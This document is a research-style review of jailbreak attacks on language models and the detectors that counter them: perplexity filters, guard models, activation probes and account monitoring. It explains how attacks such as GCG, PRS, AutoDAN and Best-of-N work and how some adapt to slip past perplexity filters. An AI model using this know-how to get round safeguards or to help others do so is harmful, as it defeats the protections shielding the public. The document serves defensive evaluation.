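# Attack success and detectability of white-box, iterative, parallel and semantic jailbreaks of large language models

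## Jailbreaks and the four categories of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The input may be a reworded question, a long invented scenario, or a plain question followed by a string of nonsense characters. Researchers publish such attacks steadily. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 methods from 2023 to 2025. Companies that offer models to the public have surrounded them with filters, so anyone who assesses or defends a model needs to know both how often an attack works and how often it is detected.

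### Safety training and its gaps

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and it picks up toxic material in the process. Later stages shape its behaviour. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how people write example answers for the model to imitate, then rank or score the model's own answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so that further training favours the ones they prefer. After this, the model will usually refuse a request for instructions to make a nerve agent.

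Researchers only partly understand why refusals fail. Peláez-González and colleagues adopt two explanations from earlier work and add a third. The first is that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so a prompt that makes a harmful answer look like the helpful one may lead the model to give it. The second is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a request in a rarely used language may be covered by the former but not the latter. The third is a general weakness of neural networks, whose output can change sharply after small input changes that would make no difference to a human reader.

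Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally. The attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request P, and the model M returns an answer R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model, finds that R fulfils the aim of P. The judge compares R with P, never with T(P), because the transformation may have hidden the aim so well that comparing R with T(P) would be useless.

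### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user sends the nerve-agent request, disguised or not, to a commercial service. The model under attack, called the target model, is only one of the obstacles the request faces. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides a model's defences into six stages, starting with training. When a request arrives, an input guard can block the prompt, and an input-modification step can rewrite it or add safety instructions. Some defences then act inside the target model as it generates an answer. Afterwards, a refinement step can revise the answer, and an output guard can read it together with the prompt and withhold it. Most real systems use only some of these defences.

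OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a working pipeline for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier checks whether a message touches one of those subjects. If it does, the message goes to a slower model, trained to reason about the company's safety policy, which blocks answers it classifies as high-risk. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the target model's activations (the numerical values inside the network) during generation. When these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output, checks the content separately, and then stops or resumes generation. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds may face closer review, tighter limits or a ban, so an attacker who gets an answer can still lose the account afterwards.

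Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time once the company added its first input and output classifiers. Those classifiers examined prompts and answers separately, so they could miss an answer that looks innocent without its question. A replacement that reads both together cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers. It also used 50% more computing power, so Anthropic now screens exchanges with a probe of the model's activations, which needs little computation, and sends only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

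Results for a model are thus different from results for a whole system, and the two are easily confused. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test excluded the production filters. Attacker models had built the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which favors Astra somewhat, although half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training.

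### What counts as success, and what counts as detection

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains an answer that the judge finds harmful. If an attack gets such answers to 60 requests out of 100, its ASR is 60%. The figure means little without the number of tries behind it. A target call is one answer that the target model generates during an attack, and the query budget is the largest number of target calls that the attack may spend on one request. Luo and Han count a request as broken if any attempt within the budget succeeds, and their baseline, which sends the harmful requests plain and undisguised, shows what this does. On Vicuna, an older open-weight model, the baseline reached 58% with five calls per request and 98% with eighty. On GPT-4o it went from 7% to 11%. Nothing about the wording had changed. (Budgets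 are one of several reasons why published rates resist comparison, along with judges and datasets.)

A detector is any mechanism other than the target model's own refusals that flags prompts, answers, internal activity or account behaviour. Its detection rate is the share of attack prompts or answers that it flags. A detector could reach 100% by flagging everything, so its detection rate must be reported with its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. An attack's stealth, or how rarely detectors flag it, is meaningful only for named detectors at a stated false positive rate.

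*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the same type, makes evading detection part of success for systems with filters, which it calls guardrails. An attack succeeds if and only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the judge finds the answer harmful. The survey therefore measures both the share of attempts that pass the guardrail and the share that also produce a harmful answer. These rates can differ because a prompt so scrambled that no filter recognises it may also be unintelligible to the target model, in which case the attack goes undetected but produces no harmful answer.

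### The four categories

White-box attacks use a model's weights, gradients or other internal values. A gradient indicates how a small change to the input would shift the output, which guides the attacker's search. The best-known example, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses gradients to find a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by complying. The suffix usually reads as gibberish. The attacker needs access to a model's internals to create the prompt, but the finished prompt is plain text that can be entered into any chat window. For white-box attacks, Luo and Han test only transfer, in which an attacker prepares prompts on one model and sends them to another.

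An iterative attack revises its prompt based on the target's earlier answers. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) both use a second language model to revise the prompt. Iterative attacks need only black-box access, which is ordinary access through a chat interface or a programming interface. Their drawback is that they query the target repeatedly about the same forbidden subject, often from one account.

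Parallel attacks make many independent attempts. They take advantage of the randomness in how models usually generate text, since a prompt refused nine times may get an answer on the tenth. Best-of-N, the standard example, sends many copies of a request with small random changes to the surface of the text, leaving a large number of near-duplicates.

A semantic attack rewords or reframes a request in readable language while keeping its aim. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) uses human persuasion techniques, and other attacks set the request inside a story or a professional task. An attack may need only one message, and because that message reads as ordinary prose, it can only be detected by its meaning.

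### Why the four do not lie on one scale

The four categories describe different aspects of an attack. "White-box" describes what the attacker can access, "iterative" and "parallel" describe how the search runs, and "semantic" describes how the prompt is worded. An attack can belong to more than one category, so white-box versus semantic is not a clean comparison.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system that turns published attacks into runnable code and tests them under common conditions, make most of this exact. They give every attack two independent labels. The first is for search, and it has four values:

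- Single-pass attacks construct one prompt and stop there.
- Stochastic sampling draws independent variants at random and keeps whichever works.
- Stateful selection moves through a store of strategies or past experience without consulting the target's answers.
- Victim-in-the-loop optimisation ("victim" being their word for the target model) queries the target repeatedly and refines the prompt accordingly.

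The last of these is the same as the iterative category, and sampling is the same as the parallel category. Stateful selection is closer to parallel than to iterative because the target's answers do not guide it.

The second label is for the carrier, the form the harmful request takes. Linguistic reframing changes the phrasing, and a contextual wrapper puts the request inside a role, narrative or document. "Semantic" refers to these two carriers. A formal wrapper expresses the request as code, an equation or a structured specification, while obfuscation hides it in a form that the target must first decode. Attacks that choose among several carriers have their own label.

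The categories overlap among the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Six attacks are iterative, with the victim model in the loop, and five of these use a contextual wrapper, which makes them semantic attacks as well. By contrast, three of the five sampling attacks rely on obfuscation. A comparison of search methods on this collection is therefore partly a comparison of carriers, such as contextual wrappers and obfuscation.

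The choice of attacks can greatly change a category's average. On GPT-5.1, Fang and colleagues find a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 50.9% for sampling attacks and 26.8% for iterative (victim-in-the-loop) attacks, and they suggest that some models are more vulnerable to many tries than to refinement. But two of the five sampling attacks, which scored 94% and 90%, are variants of a single obfuscation method. The other three average about 23.5%, slightly below the iterative mean, so the apparent advantage of sampling on this model comes from that one method.

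Access to the model is a third question, separate from both axes, because *Jailbreak Foundry* covers no white-box attacks. Access also doesn't determine whether an attack's text is readable. Peláez-González and colleagues classify 18 attacks by access and by readability, which they call "stealthiness", a narrower sense than the one above. Four of the seven white-box attacks produce readable text, and four of the eleven black-box attacks do not.

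Five well-known attacks show how the categories can be combined. Two attacks are called AutoDAN, and here the name refers to the one that uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in an everyday task.

| Attack | Access | Search | Wording | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | Guided by gradients | Unreadable suffix | White-box |
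| AutoDAN | White-box | Genetic, scored with internal values | Readable prose | White-box, semantic |
| TAP | Black-box | Revised after the target's answers | Readable scenario | Iterative, semantic |
| ReNeLLM | Black-box | Independent samples | Readable scenario | Parallel, semantic |
| Best-of-N | Black-box | Independent samples | Small surface distortions | Parallel |

Some of these placements are debatable. GCG also runs in a loop, but it isn't classed as iterative because each step uses gradients rather than the target's answers. TAP is iterative but partly parallel, since it tries several branches in each round. Xu and colleagues mark both Best-of-N and ReNeLLM as needing feedback from the target, presumably because the attacker has to know when to stop, but Fang and colleagues class ReNeLLM as sampling because no answer alters the next attempt. The two groups disagree more clearly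 about DeepInception, an attack built on nested fictional scenes, which Xu and colleagues class as multi-round and Fang and colleagues as single-pass.

### The supposed trade-off

One might expect more successful attacks to be easier to detect. A powerful search may produce strange text or require a conspicuous number of calls, while a prompt that passes for ordinary conversation may be less effective. Some evidence supports this. Peláez-González and colleagues observe that filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, easily catch unreadable prompts of the kind GCG produces.

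Other sources suggest the opposite. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes white-box attacks as typically highly effective and capable of stealth. Xu and colleagues think that attacks built on human-designed strategies, which include many readable attacks, are often easier to detect because they reuse fixed patterns. None of these remarks is a measurement of success and detection together.

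The trade-off is best treated as a hypothesis, which can be tested by comparing attacks on the same harmful requests and target model, with the same query budget and the same detectors at a fixed false positive rate. If the hypothesis is right, attacks with a higher ASR will also have a higher detection rate. An attack with a high ASR and a low detection rate would count against it, and would also be the most worrying kind for a defender. Such attacks can be identified by their undetected success rate, which is the share of harmful requests answered harmfully within the query budget before any detector flags the attack.

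## What detectors examine and how stealth is measured

An attack's undetected success rate depends on which detectors protect the target model and what evidence they use. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups detection methods by whether they examine the user's input, the generated answer, or the model's internal state. All of these can work on a single exchange. A provider also holds each account's history, which can reveal an attack even when no single message looks alarming.

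### The wording of a prompt

The simplest detectors ignore meaning and measure how strange a text is. A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities of the N tokens in a prompt, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to a choice among three equally likely tokens at every step.

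In an invented example, a readable phrase of four tokens has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Four tokens of gibberish with probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.005 have a product of one in a billion and a perplexity of about 178. A filter with a limit of 50 would pass the phrase and block the gibberish. But perplexity is an average, and the eight tokens together score only about 22, so the filter would pass them. Scoring short stretches of a prompt separately helps avoid this.

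Luo and Han list perplexity among the signals that input guards use. Computing it takes little compute, since a small language model can do the scoring, and it is well suited to detecting the garbled suffixes that GCG produces. But harmful requests in plain English and semantic attacks have low perplexity. Some harmless text, such as a list of part numbers or a message in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data, may score as high as an adversarial suffix. A perplexity filter's false positive rate should therefore be measured on the kinds of text its users send.

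### The meaning of prompts and answers

A guard model is a language model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. Some guard models are small and specialised, such as Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned on a list of harm categories that includes violence and hate speech. Developers can also instruct a general-purpose model to act as a guard model, as Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*.

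A guard model can flag a harmful request even when the prompt is fluently written. For example, an attacker might ask for nerve-agent instructions as part of a scene in a novel. To get a useful answer, the prompt still has to convey what the substance is and how much technical detail the scene needs, and the guard model can flag that combination whatever the story. The decision gets harder as the request gets closer to something a student or novelist might ask in good faith.

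Guard models also flag harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues assembled 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. Filters flagged harmless prompts such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved and one for a poem about the Holocaust. Errors were most common in the physical harm category. Xin and colleagues conclude that the filters, though they do far more than match keywords, still react to words that often accompany harmful content.

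Checking the answer as well as the prompt gives a system a second chance to detect a jailbreak. Even when the prompt disguises its aim, the answer usually has to contain the harmful information in a form that the attacker can read. Xin and colleagues tested CodeChameleon, an attack that presents a request as a programming task, against GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 1% of the prompts and 53% of the answers. The attack succeeded on 54% of requests, though the flagged answers were not necessarily the successful ones.

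Attackers can also try to disguise the model's answer. Anthropic developed its exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, in response to this problem. Disguising the answer also makes the target model less accurate, because it must solve the problem and encode the solution at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for two attacks of this general type, using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks concerns them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

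### How developers train a guard model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guard models that Anthropic trains starting from a constitution, a written set of rules naming permitted and forbidden content. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every category. The developers expand this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks, and they add a large pool of harmless text to limit false positives. When the policy changes, they can edit the rules and generate new training data.

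In the first version, the output classifier estimated after every token the probability that the target model's complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once that estimate crossed a threshold. This lets a service display text as the model generates it, without waiting for a check of the whole answer.

A flag helps only if the system acts on it in time. During testing, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. In fact, a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. An evaluator who counted every flagged attack as failed would have missed this.

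### The target model's internal activity

While a model generates text, it computes a long list of activations at each token. These tend to differ between harmful and harmless exchanges, and a detector can exploit the difference. The usual tool is a linear probe. If a is the list of activations at some token, the probe computes

probability of harm = σ(w·a + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

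Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on activations from every layer of the model. Two changes to the training mattered a great deal. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not cause a whole conversation to be flagged. They also gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, because their labels apply to entire exchanges and a harmful exchange often opens with harmless text. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to score harmless openings as partly harmful.

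The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation, because the target model has already computed the activations it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

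On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the best probe let through some 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the guard model tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or averaging two guard models. Anthropic argues that internal activity is also harder to manipulate than output. The 7,000 exchanges cannot settle this, because the attackers were not trying to fool a probe.

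Other detectors examine gradients. GradSafe pairs a prompt with a compliant reply and checks whether the resulting gradients resemble those of known jailbreaks. Probes and gradient-based detectors both require access to the model's internals, which a company that uses a model through an API doesn't have. A probe must also be trained for the model it protects. These are minor obstacles for the model's provider.

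### The history of an account

Some attacks are easier to recognise across many messages than in a single one. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time, which slows any attack that needs many calls to the target model. A provider can also group messages that resemble each other or return to the same forbidden subject. If enough evidence accumulates, staff can review the account and suspend it. Luo and Han cite detection risk as one reason for limiting the query budget.

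An account's history can help detect an attacker even when most prompts pass unnoticed. Suppose a detector flags each of an attacker's prompts independently with a probability of 5%. Over 80 prompts, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98%. Suspending every account at its first flag would be a poor policy, however, because with a false positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of at least one flag. If the provider waits for three flags, it catches the attacker 77% of the time and the harmless user about 1.4% of the time.

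These figures overstate how well the method works, because flags are not really independent. A toxicologist's messages may all score close to the threshold, so three false alarms in a week would be unsurprising. That is a good reason to have a person review an account before closing it. An attack that succeeds with its first message leaves no earlier messages to examine, although the provider can still act afterwards.

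According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, OpenAI's monitor for o3 and o4-mini blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. OpenAI acknowledged that these message-level tests did not account for users who try again with new wording, and it relied partly on human oversight to cover that gap. The figure comes without a false positive rate, so it does not show how often the monitor blocks harmless prompts.

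Public figures on account monitoring are scarce. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions detection mechanisms that look for scaled attempts to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists offline monitoring and investigation among its production safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that users of Fable 5 must agree to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Whatever the reason for that rule, stored conversations let a provider review earlier messages once an account attracts suspicion.

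Most robustness tests leave out account-level review. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of Fable 5.1, an attacking model could make up to 400 calls. It learned whenever the safeguards blocked it, and it could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A live account with such a record might well come under review long before its 400th call. The rate of undetected success in deployment could therefore be lower than a test of the classifiers alone suggests, but measuring the difference requires account-level data.

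### Detection rates and thresholds

Xin and colleagues report two detection rates for each attack. The input detection rate is the share of attack prompts that a detector flags, and the output detection rate is the share of attempts whose answers it flags. Both use the full set of harmful requests as the denominator, so the same attempt can count toward both. If a detector flags 60 of 100 prompts and 30 of the 100 answers, between 10 and 40 attempts escape both checks.

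The pass rate here is the share of attempts that escape both checks, including those the target model refused. DeepInception obtained no harmful answers from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, so its undetected success rate would be zero, even though 27% of its attempts passed OpenAI's filter.

A more serious difficulty is that most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for raising a flag. The following invented figures describe one detector and two attacks at three possible thresholds.

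| Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | Attack A flagged | Attack B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 65% | 95% |

At the highest threshold, attack B looks much stealthier than attack A, since nine in ten of B's prompts go unflagged, but at the lowest threshold the order reverses. This is because A's prompts are a mix of blatant and unrecognisable ones, while almost all of B's are mildly suspicious. Comparisons of stealth should therefore give results at several false positive rates where possible.

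The row that matters in practice depends on how rare attacks are. If a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are instances of attack A, the detector flags 55 attacks and about 10,000 harmless exchanges at the middle threshold. At the highest threshold, it flags 40 attacks and about 1,000 harmless exchanges. Unless the possible harm is extreme, a provider that blocks every flagged exchange will choose the highest threshold, missing 15 more attacks but blocking about 9,000 fewer harmless exchanges. Stealth measured at a false positive rate of 10% is a poor guide to stealth on such a service.

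Real detectors differ just as widely. Xin and colleagues ran six detectors on their paired prompts with no jailbreak applied, and timed the detectors separately on a set of attacks.

| Detector | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per attack sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation filter | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
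| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

(Xin and colleagues give the times in seconds in their table and in milliseconds in their text. Seconds must be right, as a large reasoning model cannot read and assess an exchange in seven milliseconds.)

PromptGuard flagged every prompt, harmful or not, so its detection rates of nearly 100% against most jailbreaks are not evidence that it can recognize them. This weakens a main conclusion of Xin and colleagues, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, because PromptGuard is one of the two filters they single out as most effective. The evidence is stronger for the other, o3, though it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts and cost about one US cent per sample. Llama Guard detected nearly as many undisguised harmful requests as o3, ran far faster, and produced fewer than half as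 many false positives.

The harmless prompts in this test were also unusually difficult to classify, since each shared its topic with a harmful one. Llama Guard would presumably flag much less than 6% of ordinary conversation. A false positive rate depends on the detector, the threshold and the set of harmless inputs.

### Detectors in service

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on detectors built for deployment, and they show how widely a detector's threshold can vary. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype tuned for robustness. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 people actively took part. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype would have refused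 about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

To make the system usable, they expanded the rules on permitted content and chose new thresholds for the input and output classifiers, looking for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The resulting system, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the compute needed to generate answers by 23.7%. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

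The thousands of hours of human effort tested the prototype, which refused nearly half of its traffic, and not the usable version. Sharma and colleagues tested the usable version with automated attacks and with a sample of the prompts that people had written against the prototype. It did better than the prototype on that sample, but as they point out, those prompts were not written to attack it.

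The successor system pairs a probe with a guard model. The probe escalates some exchanges to the guard model, and the system judges those on a weighted average of the two scores. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, counting a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

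| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by human attackers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computation is credible. Anthropic reports that the final design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The evidence for robustness is weaker. The final design has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but only one vulnerability was found, and a second would have raised its rate above those of the two previous designs. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two guard models, though this took considerable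 effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction, but the two figures come from different classifiers, thresholds and periods of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, including any real attacks, so the false positive rate on that traffic is at most slightly above one exchange in 2,000 and may be lower.

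Anthropic has since deployed much broader filters on more capable models. It launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Flagged requests usually went to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites the company's early estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This rate is per session, so it cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges in the earlier system.

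The effect was far greater than average for people with scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%. The test's questions are harmless, but many concern biology and chemistry.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. Anthropic still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very probably innocent. Its cybersecurity filters follow the same policy. For Fable 5.1, released in September, a probe picks out traffic related to cybersecurity and a guard model helps decide what to block. Anthropic expects fewer false positives than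 at the launch of Fable 5 but more than with Claude Opus 5, because it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is more capable in cybersecurity.

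## White-box attacks: powerful search and unusual text

In a white-box attack, the attacker does most of the work before sending anything to the target service, searching for a prompt on a model whose internal values they can read. The service's detectors can examine only what users send, so the provider may never see this search, but the resulting prompt is often easy to recognise.

### What inside access adds

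People who attack a model through a chat window see only its answers. Most changes to a refused prompt lead to another refusal, so these attackers rarely learn whether a change helped. An attacker who can see token probabilities can detect small gains. If a change raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still refuse nearly every time, but the attacker knows to keep the change.

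Gradients also help an attacker choose which changes to try. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token suffixes, and about 320,000 ways to replace a single token in any one of them. An attacker with only probabilities has to run the model once for each replacement to learn its effect, while a gradient estimates the effects of all of them at once. The estimates are rough because they assume the model's response to a change is linear, so the attack still has to test the promising candidates.

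Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built GCG on this idea in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their search raises the probability of a compliant opening rather than a complete harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and they wanted a suffix that would work for many requests. The attack relies on models usually continuing to comply once they have begun.

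"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reports results for a single suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests and then tested on 100 new ones. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided method, did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2, and two other gradient-based methods never exceeded 6% on either model. Access to gradients therefore doesn't guarantee success, which depends largely on how the search uses them.

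A compliant opening is also only a proxy for a harmful answer. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested a variant of GCG with a more random search. On a small Llama model, the variant raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 68.7% to 73.6%, but GPT-4o judged about as many answers harmful as with standard GCG.

### Why the text turns out strange

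GCG's objective does not reward readable text, and nearly all sequences of tokens are unreadable. Suppose that at each position 100 of the 32,000 tokens would read naturally. Then only about one in 10²⁵ ten-token suffixes would read naturally throughout, so a search that can use any token will almost certainly produce an unreadable suffix. These suffixes tend to mix word fragments, scraps of code and several alphabets.

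Requiring fluent text removes most of these candidates. It also makes each token depend on its neighbours, which is probably the greater obstacle. Replacing one word of a sentence with a token chosen by gradient usually breaks the grammar, and repairing it may take several more changes, each of which can undo the gain. The search has to test more candidates for each improvement and may get stuck at a weaker prompt. Readable white-box attacks do exist, including AutoDAN, which recombines and rewords whole prompts and keeps those that make a compliant opening more probable.

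### A common limit on fluency

Researchers have usually measured different attacks by different criteria, such as readability, running time or number of queries. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) tests five attacks under the same conditions. Every attack sends a single message, every target model has the same safety instructions, and every prompt must pass the same perplexity filter.

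The filter uses a very simple language model, which looks only at pairs of adjacent tokens, or bigrams. They counted the bigrams in a collection of one trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. The probability of a token v after a token u is

P(v | u) = (number of times u is followed by v) / (number of times u occurs)

with a small correction so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter computes perplexity from these probabilities over every run of eight tokens and rejects the prompt if any run reaches 38,276.

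They chose this limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass, and about the same share of prompts in a separate collection of ordinary instructions did, giving a false positive rate of about 0.1%. A large language model would measure fluency more finely, but its perplexities would not be comparable across target models, and it would itself be open to adversarial inputs. A table of bigrams is the same for every target, takes almost no compute to consult, and shows exactly which pair of tokens made a prompt suspicious. Sequences longer than two tokens worked less well, since even a trillion tokens contain too few examples of each.

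The study measures computation by counting the arithmetic operations needed to produce each jailbreak, including those of any helper or judge model the attack runs. This allows attacks to be compared regardless of hardware. The study controls computation less strictly than fluency, because each attack keeps its own stopping rule and some use more computation than others. The count also omits work done in advance, so it understates the total for AutoDAN and PRS, which start from ready-made text.

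The test used 300 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and ten open-weight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model judged the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 92% of 2,000 answers. The percentages below are success rates averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | How it builds a prompt | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
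|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token changes, scored by probability | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Token changes guided by gradients | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Recombined and reworded prompts | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Request rewritten by a language model | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Suffix assembled from likely tokens | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper's own table gives GCG an average of 9% under the filter, but the ten results in that column average 0.9%.)

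The filter almost reversed the ranking of the attacks in their original form. PRS and GCG fell from the top two places to the bottom two, and AutoDAN came first. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted all five attacks to the filter, the original ranking returned, and the filter reduced the success rate of the strongest attack by about seven percentage points. A defender who tested only the original versions would have wrongly concluded that the filter stopped token-level attacks.

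Boreiko and colleagues conclude too broadly that attacks that search over tokens greatly outperform attacks that use a language model to write the prompt. Most of the gap comes from PRS, which surrounds the harmful request with a ready-made template, while GCG does not. PRS has no access to gradients but succeeds three times as often as GCG, so greater access to the model cannot explain its lead. GCG and AutoDAN are close after adaptation, with GCG doing better on six models and AutoDAN on four. AutoDAN and PAIR also used Mixtral, an older open-weight model, to write their text, and might have done better with a stronger one.

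The averages also hide large differences between models. Adapted GCG succeeded on 60% of requests with Vicuna-13B and none with Llama 3.2 1B. Adapted PRS had its lowest success rate, 45%, on Gemma 7B, which often began to comply with the opening that the attack targeted and then immediately refused.

### What the filter leaves open

A prompt can pass this filter and still be unreadable. On Llama 2 7B, adapting PRS cut the median bigram perplexity of its prompts from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's limit. Measured with Llama 2, their perplexity was still about 56,000, over ten times the limit of 5,000 that 99.9% of natural text would meet. A filter based on Llama 2 would presumably have rejected most of them.

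In a smaller test with 50 requests, PRS succeeded on 90% without a filter and still succeeded on 62% after adapting to either a bigram filter or one based on Llama 2's perplexity. Adapting to the bigram filter raised the median amount of computation by about half, while adapting to the Llama 2 filter raised it nearly sevenfold. Boreiko and colleagues regard this extra computation as false security, since a better-funded attacker can pay for it. A defender might reasonably value it anyway, because many attackers have limited means.

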